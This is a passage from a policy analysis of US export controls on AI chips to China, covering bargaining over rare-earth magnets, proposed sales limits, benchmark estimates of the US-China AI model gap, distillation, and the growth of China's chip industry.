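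Yet China needs tools more than anything else to make its own advanced chips. ITIF would therefore keep the controls on them, though it admits that they cost American and allied toolmakers money. It argues that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Triolo disagrees and would lift all controls on tools for making memory chips. The revenue argument is strongest for tools, which even some opponents of chip controls would rather not sell to China.

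### Bargaining

A third group of supporters argues that chip sales are worthwhile, even if they are not good in themselves, because China will give up something more valuable in return. Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, and the Busan truce was a larger exchange of the same kind.

Triolo makes the fullest case that refusing to bargain harms the United States. In this account, broad American controls led Beijing to build its own licensing system for critical minerals, which it had been preparing since 2022 and brought into force in April 2025. All US missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, and Triolo does not think China will ever license these magnets for American military use. The United States will eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reproduce part of the supply chain, and Triolo expects Chinese leverage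 to constrain American policy for at least a decade, until that effort succeeds. Controls also help hardliners in Beijing, who can present them as an attempt to hold back China's economy.

Chip controls were one cause of this, but not the only one. China announced the April 2025 licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, and its near-monopoly on refining would have given it leverage in any trade war. Still, Triolo is right that the US now has to weigh each of its restrictions against a Chinese one.

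Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Trump had approved action on chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled. Lutnick thought acting would start a trade war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, and Trump also worried aloud about "a blow-up with China". The Commerce Department provided a small test of that concern when it announced the rule on remote access anyway on 16 November 2026. China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as economic coercion and promised "necessary measures".

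Three days after the announcement, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, though the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. China then extended its pause on the minerals ban. So a moderate tightening did not cause the breakdown that Lutnick feared, at least within weeks. But a rule aimed mainly at data centres outside China is a mild provocation, and Beijing might react differently if Washington withdrew the H200 licences.

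It is also unclear how much the concessions have achieved. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who judge that Trump gained little from three summits with Xi in 2026. Fair terms are hard to set because the two sides are exchanging different kinds of goods. A processor works for years after delivery, but China can stop shipping magnets whenever a licence expires. The exchange could still be worthwhile if the United States used the truce to build its own magnet factories.

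### Why denial might fail

The last argument is that the controls cannot preserve a lead because they give China a reason and an opportunity to replace American products. Before the controls, a Chinese chip factory had little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine when it could buy a reliable American one. Once it loses access to the American machine, it has to use the local one, and its engineers help the supplier fix the faults. Triolo writes that every restricted factory "becomes a technology incubator for Chinese domestic toolmakers". Some of those toolmakers now compete with American companies outside China.

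The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, explains the same process with the theory of weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made popular. A country at the centre of a global network, such as the chip supply chain, can cut others off from it. But each time it does so, the others have more reason to build alternatives that bypass it, and its central position becomes less valuable. Judging how far this has gone in Chinese chipmaking requires data on output and yields, not just the theory.

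Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, adds in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that chips matter less than they used to. He compares denying China chips to a "speed bump". Training a leading model takes the best processors, but factories and government agencies can run a finished model on weaker ones if they have enough of them. Hsu thinks China now mainly lacks working systems, including data centres, cooling, networks and organisations that know how to use AI, and no single processor can provide those.

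The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a theory that supports Hsu's emphasis on use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the most important inventions are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity across many industries but take decades to do so. The country that spreads them furthest through its economy gains the most, even if others invented them. This differs from the common belief that countries rise by dominating new industries and collecting the profits. To spread a technology widely, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses, more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

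Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, then a major new industry. But the United States overtook the other powers economically, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing. A century later Japan dominated several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to use more widely.

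The Internet Governance Project concludes from Ding's work that using a technology widely matters more than being first with it, and that Washington should encourage American companies to advance faster instead of obstructing China. This is sensible advice for domestic policy, but it does not follow that the United States should sell chips to China. Spreading AI through an economy takes a lot of compute, because every additional user needs some. China aims to have AI in 90% of its economy by 2030, according to Triolo, and imported chips could help it do so. If Ding is right, large numbers of older processors may be more useful to China than a few of the newest.

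Ding's theory also conflicts with the revenue argument, because he denies that profits in a leading industry are what raise a country above its rivals. His theory supports looser controls mainly if Chinese chips are already good and plentiful enough for everyday use, so that withholding American ones would hardly slow adoption. Huang claims they are, arguing that China's abundant energy lets it make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But Chinese labs report compute shortages, which suggests that China has not yet done so.

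### Will China stay or leave?

The dependence argument's assumption that China will buy American chips and find it hard to stop contradicts the assumption, in the stronger version of the futility argument, that China will replace them whatever Washington does. Patel raised this with Huang, asking how Nvidia could expect to beat Huawei in open competition if China would be doing the same thing without Nvidia anyway. Huang replied that "in the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

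Selling chips to China could slow Huawei down if the controls are what made Chinese developers switch to it, since they would still prefer Nvidia and return to it when they could. The policy would fail if Beijing wants its own chips even when better ones are for sale. Sacks moved from the first view towards the second within five months. In December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks complained that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" because they wanted independence in semiconductors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

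Other supporters of looser controls had already concluded that sales to China may win customers for a few years but will not keep them. ITIF notes that China has long aimed for at least 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade. Hsu thinks repeated American restrictions have taught Chinese companies to value a steady supply over a somewhat better chip.

Offering to loosen controls in exchange for Chinese concessions conflicts with both arguments. If controls did China no harm, Beijing would have no reason to make concessions to have them lifted. If sales benefited the United States by making China dependent, Beijing would again have no reason to make concessions, and might well demand some for letting the chips in. Bargaining also requires Washington to be able to stop sales when talks go badly, and that risk leads Chinese customers to buy from Huawei. Lutnick presented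 H20 sales both as a way to keep China buying American chips and as part of a magnet deal, but the second purpose undermined the first.

A more consistent case for loosening would not rely on lasting dependence. It would be that American chips will lose bargaining value as Huawei improves, so the US should sell them while they can still fetch a good price. Huang came close to this argument when he said, "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" The case then depends on how much the sales bring in and how much compute they give China. Huang mostly avoided Patel's questions about compute, and eventually answered, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

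### Selling within limits

Several proposals revive an older approach by trying to keep some of the benefits of sales while limiting what China gains. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), US policy before 2022 generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration abandoned that goal and sought as large a lead as possible.

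The Trump administration reportedly plans to sell chips that are "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Triolo's "sliding scale" would also move with the industry's progress. Officials would regularly update their definition of cutting-edge technology with advice from a standing panel of experts, and control only technology that met the definition. Triolo suggests drawing the line at Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, or even at Feynman, due in 2028. Either choice would leave Blackwell chips uncontrolled.

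Two other proposals would base the limit on the chips China makes. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Lutnick. It would let American companies sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow only chips that match China's latest widely available ones. Both plans exclude prototypes, so Chinese companies could not raise the limit with a single advanced chip. Both would also restrict quantity by comparing the two countries' total stocks of AI compute, not just their annual chip production.

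| Proposal | Best chip China could buy | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | About 18 months behind the American frontier | For the H200, half of what the maker has shipped for American use |
| Triolo's sliding scale | Just below a regularly updated cutting edge | None specified |
| Moolenaar's rolling threshold | Marginally better than China's best volume product | Chinese compute at no more than 10% of American |
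| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Equal to China's latest widely available chip | American compute at about 8 or 9 times Chinese |

Letting China buy chips that stay a fixed lag behind the best American ones keeps it behind, but also lets the hardware available to it improve as fast as American hardware does. Suppose the best American chip doubles in performance every 18 months, while the best Chinese-made chip improves by a quarter over the same period. Suppose also that the chip China may buy starts out about a third better than its own, which is roughly the H200's advantage in processing power over Huawei's 910C.

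| Performance (newest American chip at start = 100) | Start | After 18 months | After 36 months | After 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest American chip | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Best chip China may buy under the lag | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Best Chinese-made chip | 38 | 48 | 59 | 74 |

After four and a half years, the lag is still 18 months and the newest American chip is still twice as good as the one China may buy. But the chips China may buy are now eight times as good as at the start, while Chinese manufacturers have less than doubled the performance of their own. If China had been allowed to buy only chips that matched its own, the American advantage in performance per chip would have grown from 2.6 times to nearly 11 times. Moolenaar warns in his letter that using American chips as the benchmark would let Chinese AI develop "at a far greater speed".

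Nvidia's B200 reached customers around the start of 2025, so a strict 18-month rule would already allow its sale. The B200 still faces a presumption of denial, which suggests that the administration is not applying the lag mechanically. But the administration could justify B200 sales at any time with the same reasoning it used for the H200.

Limiting exports to chips no more powerful than China's own has its own drawback. The H200 would exceed that limit, so Nvidia would have to design another weaker chip for China, as it did with the H20. The new chip would sell only if Chinese companies chose it over an equally powerful Huawei processor that their government wants them to buy, and their only reason to do so would be Nvidia's software. If the dependence argument is right, the software should be enough. If few companies bought the chip, that would suggest that earlier customers were paying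 for performance, and that sales under this limit would bring in little money.

A country can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, which is a weakness of all the rules about quality that a limit on quantity addresses. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI compute as China, and that the existing cap on H200 sales could let in as many as 2 million chips. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and American compute stays constant, their target of 8 to 1 would allow China's total compute to grow by a quarter. Moolenaar's limit would allow no sales until the ratio rose above 10 to 1.

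A fixed ratio shares some of the problem of a fixed lag, because the amount of compute China may own grows with the American total. If American compute doubled, an 8-to-1 rule would let China's double too, with imports supplying whatever its own factories did not. Phillips-Robins and Tan want the rules to become stricter over time, which would help, but each tightening would be another chance for lobbying and Chinese objections.

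Officials would also have to know how much compute China has. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Moolenaar would have intelligence agencies produce an estimate every year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that those agencies rarely do this kind of commercial analysis, and that one bad estimate could distort a whole year of licences. The effects would last even longer, because chips stay in use for years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the 2023 controls.

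## How long a lead in AI models lasts

Compute matters in this dispute mainly because of the AI models it makes possible, and American leads over China in models have been short. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The United States stayed ahead because its labs kept releasing better models, though Chinese labs usually matched each one within a year.

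The best available estimate of how long a lead lasts when policy stays the same is seven months, but it comes from a period when the chip controls were already in force. Washington introduced them five months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the estimate can't be compared with one from years of free trade in chips. Chinese labs also got round the controls to some extent throughout the period.

### From index points to months

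Epoch compares AI models using their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It analyses the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. This lets Epoch place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

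Epoch measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding the last time the best American score was no more than a point higher. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Because labs release models at intervals, the gap can change a lot overnight. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. OpenAI had clearly passed that level on 11 December 2025, so the gap was seven months. The next day, the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. After such a release, the gap grows by a day each day until a Chinese lab releases a better model. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from Epoch of 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow a gap of about three months to a little over five.

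Epoch AI separately compared closed models with open-weight ones, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed model. For the four-month figure, Epoch counted a model as having caught up if, given the statistical uncertainty, there was at least a 5% chance that it was better. The lag would be six months if catching up required a higher score.

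Converting points into months requires assuming a rate of progress. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, an 8-point gap equals 12 × 8 ÷ 15 = 6.4 months. If it gains 24 points a year, the same gap equals only 4 months. Both rates are realistic. Epoch finds an average gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. But the best American score rose 5.5 points in eleven weeks between February and April 2026, a pace of about 26 points a year. So when the gap measured in months shrinks, it may only be because American labs have sped up, while China remains as many points behind as before.

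### Public and private tests

Estimates of the lead differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. DeepSeek reported results about as good as those of American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, judged the model to be about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern for a model released in June by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. GLM-5.2 came within two points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics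 tests but scored only 42% on PortBench. CAISI rated it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

One reason is that a lab can train for a public test, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into its training data. Another is that many public tests have become too easy. When every good model scores above 95%, the scores can't show which is best.

*How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 study by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Counting only Chinese open models hardly changed the results, at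 least for the period since July 2024.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI funded one of the private benchmarks and had access to most of its problems. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies run the models badly. But these problems do not easily explain a twofold difference, and the team suspects that the gap on real work is even larger.

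The news site The Decoder doubts CAISI's neutrality and notes that CAISI's results show the gap widening, while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. CAISI is hardly disinterested, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate that DeepSeek lags by eight months agrees with the WeirdML team's private figure.

Whether the lead is growing or shrinking is less certain. The WeirdML team found that the gap had grown since January 2025, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it had shrunk for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that American models made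 in April 2026.

### Gaps in per cent

The press reports much smaller gaps, usually as percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap "has effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464.

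Under the usual chess rating formula, a model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of the votes. Expressing this lead as 2.7% means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win exactly as often as before, but the lead would fall to 1.6%.

Arena shows that China has caught up a great deal since May 2023, when the gap was over 300 points, according to Fortune. A gap that size would have given GPT-4 about 85% of the votes. But Arena's visitors mostly ask everyday questions, which any leading model now answers well, and they may prefer a pleasant style to a better answer. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that labs can tune their models to do well on Arena.

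Other percentages have similar limits. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. These figures don't measure how hard it is to close the last few per cent, which could take a year on a difficult test.

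### The reception of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made these disagreements public in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as at "a crucial crossroads". In results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at most seven weeks old.

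In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on an early estimate of K3's Epoch score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out several steps by themselves. Moonshot's own list of tests also leaned heavily towards agents and images, and included none on hacking or long documents.

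K3 did much worse in some of the areas that Moonshot left out. It trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's test of very hard mathematics. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 browser flaws, while the best American models did so on about 20. So K3 had roughly caught up in web design and ordinary coding but was well behind in the skills that worry security officials most.

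These measures all give the age of the American model that China has just matched. For policy, it would be more useful to know how long China will take to match today's best model, but nobody can observe that yet. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. If current trends continued, Moonshot or Z.ai would reach its level about seven to 12 months later, most likely around the end of December.

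### How rivals catch up

A follower starts with an advantage because it knows that something can be done. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model trained to reason at length could solve much harder problems, but it did not explain its method in detail. DeepSeek worked out its own version within months and published it. For each problem, its technique has the model write several answers, scores them by fixed rules and trains the model towards the better ones. Other labs, including American ones, could copy the published method directly.

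Open weights save even more work, because a developer can continue training a finished model for its own purposes. Most of the best open models are now Chinese, so open weights probably spread skills among Chinese companies more than they bring them from America. This helps explain the "growing depth" CAISI saw in Chinese AI when it tested a Moonshot model in late 2025.

When experienced researchers change jobs, they also take with them much unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead its basic AI research in early 2025. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist later that year.

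The most disputed route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Without those answers, they would need far more compute or expert labour to teach their model to handle the same problems. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

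A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data. Recent delays partly support the official's claim. Z.ai missed its November 2026 date for GLM-5.5 partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But distillation better explains why Chinese models follow closely than why they sometimes come first, as K3 did on a popular test of web design. Chip controls do little to stop distillation or improvements in engineering, algorithms and data.

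### What may keep the gap open

Most ideas for improving a model fail, and a lab can find out which ones work only by trying them. A lab with more compute can run more of these experiments at once and at a more realistic scale. It can also serve more users, who bring in revenue and show where the model goes wrong. More compute would be an even bigger advantage if AI systems came to do much of the research.

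Chinese labs partly make up for a shortage of compute with efficient models. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far as the other two. A low price per task also does not help a company that has too few chips to serve its customers.

American labs also have much more money. According to the previous year's edition of the Stanford index, private investors put $109 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion into those in China. These figures leave out Chinese state funds and large companies' spending on their own AI work, so they overstate the difference in total spending. Chinese labs can also raise a lot of money when investors believe in them. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value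 rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, CAISI reports. If such companies still can't buy enough good chips, money is no longer their main problem.

Comparisons of publicly available models may also leave out the best American ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model of similar quality, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June. A comparison made in those three and a half months would have understated the American lead. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs do so more, because they test more thoroughly for safety and face legal uncertainty over releasing models with strong hacking skills.

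### How much of the gap is due to compute

Most estimates put China between four and ten months behind the United States, which is closer than the gap in compute would suggest. The United States has roughly ten times as much compute, and by McGuire's figure, the compute used in frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. Tenfold growth takes about 19 months at that rate, so China would be about that far behind if capability depended on compute alone. Catching up must therefore take considerably less compute than leading.

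Epoch AI also estimates how much compute went into the final training run of many models. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative because their makers have not published them.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
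| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

Two comparisons support the view that compute causes the gap. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, and Qwen3 scored higher. So Alibaba's engineers do not seem to be worse at using compute, although gpt-oss was a small model that OpenAI gave away, not its best. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss, used about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored 5 points higher, a lead of four or five months at the usual rate of progress.

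xAI probably used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 was the worse model. Four months later, the Chinese company Moonshot nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. These figures understate the compute the Chinese models required, because they leave out experiments and the generation of any answers from other models used in training. But that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

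The companies' later results also suggest that chips alone are not enough to build a leading model. Moonshot's K3 scored higher at its release than any model from Google, Meta or xAI in Epoch AI's data, although all three have far more compute than Moonshot. The French developer Mistral can buy any American chip it can afford, but its best model in April 2026 had 143 points, against 151 for a Moonshot model released the same month. Skill, money and management evidently matter a great deal, and a country with plenty of chips could still have mediocre models.

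China may trail partly by choice. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in April 2026 that Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool for manufacturing, medicine and other industries, and is not aiming for systems that match human abilities in general. That description fits officials better than it fits Moonshot or DeepSeek, which clearly compete for the top of the rankings.

Compute is probably a substantial cause of the gap among well-run labs, but not the only one. More chips would then shorten the Chinese lag by months at most, because the lag is only months long. The gain could be larger if the chips allowed a Chinese lab to take the lead.

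The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide better evidence. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Moonshot and Z.ai have an interest in making the rule look harmful, but their 2027 release dates will be easy to check. The cause of any delay will be harder to establish because American labs are also clamping down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Chinese developers may therefore lose access to chips and to American models' answers within the same few months.

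## Whether export controls slow or speed China's chip industry

How much losing American chips hurts Chinese AI developers depends on what Chinese factories can supply instead. Critics of the controls expect those factories to supply plenty of chips before long, and think the controls will have helped by giving Huawei and its suppliers a captive market. China's chip industry is growing fast, but it is much harder to show that the controls are the reason, and the answer differs between AI chips and the tools used to make them.

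### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

American controls once aimed to hold Huawei and SMIC at 10 nanometres, but in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considered the phone important mainly for what it revealed about the rest of the industry. Progress since then has been slower. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei phone and found an improved SMIC process that packs transistors more tightly than the 7-nanometre one, but less tightly than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

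SMIC does not publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. If a wafer costs the same either way, each working chip costs 50% more at a 40% yield than at a 60% yield. SMIC is also much smaller than TSMC. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-owned Global Times. TSMC took in about ten times as much in the same quarter of 2025.

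China has come much closer in ordinary memory. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was $17.8 billion, seven times its revenue a year earlier and more than five times SMIC's. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity, better yields and higher prices during a worldwide shortage of DRAM. Li (2026) reports in *China memory catch-up broadens* that YMTC is approaching SK hynix's share of revenue in NAND flash, the memory that stores files when the power is off. YMTC has been on the US Entity List since December 2022.

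CXMT has started to make HBM3E, the generation of HBM used in the H200, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reports that no Chinese company yet produces HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without saying who manufactures it. But profits from the DRAM shortage are giving CXMT more resources for HBM, as Wang (2026) explains in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*.

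Naura and AMEC supply Chinese factories with etching and deposition machines that handle many production steps well. Lithography is the big gap, because SMIC still depends on ASML's older machines and China's own EUV machine is only a prototype.

Huawei has an ambitious schedule for its Ascend processors. In September 2025 it announced a new generation for each of the next three years, with the 960 series due at the end of 2027. It has since moved one version, the 960DT, up to early 2027. By the specifications Huawei gave in 2025, a 960 would perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000 (2,000 × 8), almost exactly the H200's. Huawei would reach that level nearly three years after Nvidia, and its chip would have less than half the TPP of a B200. The schedule also depends on a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory from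 an unnamed source, and Huawei's launch dates do not indicate how many chips customers will be able to get.

### Most of China's market, little of the world's output

Chinese companies now supply most of the AI chips that China buys. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to take 56% of the Chinese AI server market in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take another 23%. Foreign suppliers would keep 21%, down from 34% in 2025. Another research firm, IDC, found a smaller Chinese lead in chips shipped in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34%, while the five Chinese suppliers that IDC named had 47% in total, led by Huawei with 28% and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7%.

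Yet an estimate that Zhang cites for the same six months has China supplying only 6% of the world's AI chips by value and the United States 94%. Both sets of figures can be right, because local companies' market share depends as much on what others sell as on what they make themselves. Suppose a country makes 20 chips and imports 80, so its own companies have 20% of the market. If export controls cut imports to 15, the local companies' share rises to 57% (20 ÷ 35), even though they make no more chips than before.

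Something similar has happened in China. The country accounts for an estimated 20% to 30% of world demand. If Chinese chipmakers sell nearly everything at home, their 6% of world supply covers between a fifth and three-tenths of that demand. Imports meet part of the rest, which presumably also includes orders that nobody in China can fill.

Chip counts also don't show how much each chip can do. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, which have about three-quarters of the H200's TPP, their combined TPP would have equalled that of only about 190,000 B200s. Nvidia sells B200-class processors by the million. Huawei can therefore lead the Chinese suppliers and still make, by McGuire's estimate, only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

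Chinese production has also grown, so shrinking imports only partly explain the larger market share. Huawei's shipments for those six months compare with estimates of 200,000 to 800,000 for all of 2025. But some of Huawei's earlier growth did not come from Chinese manufacturing. The historian Chris Miller notes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC before the route closed in 2024. In mid-2025, those chips were a larger source of supply for Huawei than China's own factories.

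### What China was already doing

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how China's chip industry would have grown without them, and the Chinese government was spending heavily on it long before October 2022. It set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added a second, of about 204 billion, in 2019. CXMT and YMTC both date from 2016. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites an industry estimate that state support from 2014 to 2030 will total well over $150 billion.

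The spending did increase afterwards. A third fund followed in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. In early 2025 Chinese investment in chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% while total investment in chips dipped, as one would expect if the industry were preparing to lose its foreign suppliers. Only the first fund clearly came before any serious American restriction. Washington had begun pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines in 2018, and it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, five months before the second fund.

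Beijing has also created demand for Chinese chips and chipmaking tools by requiring their use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a chip factory must buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers, Reuters reported in December. Officials enforce this rule less strictly on the most advanced production lines, where Chinese machines often cannot do the job.

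Both requirements can work without an American export ban, but a government can impose them much more easily when foreign supplies are unreliable, because the companies that have to buy the inferior product can see the reason for it. So the controls probably made Beijing's existing policy easier to carry out, even if they did not start it. CXMT's boom owes at least as much to the memory shortage, which has also enriched its Korean and American competitors.

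### What happened to the companies

Economists try to get around the problem with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares companies affected by the controls with similar companies that were not. If the two groups followed similar trends before the controls and diverged afterward, the controls are a likely cause.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the New York Fed study that Triolo cites, identified 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers went onto the Entity List or one of two related lists between 2010 and 2022. They compared these suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Within 20 days, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion. Over the following three years, their revenue fell 8.6% and their workforce 6.6%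 relative to the comparison group. Their capital spending did not change significantly.

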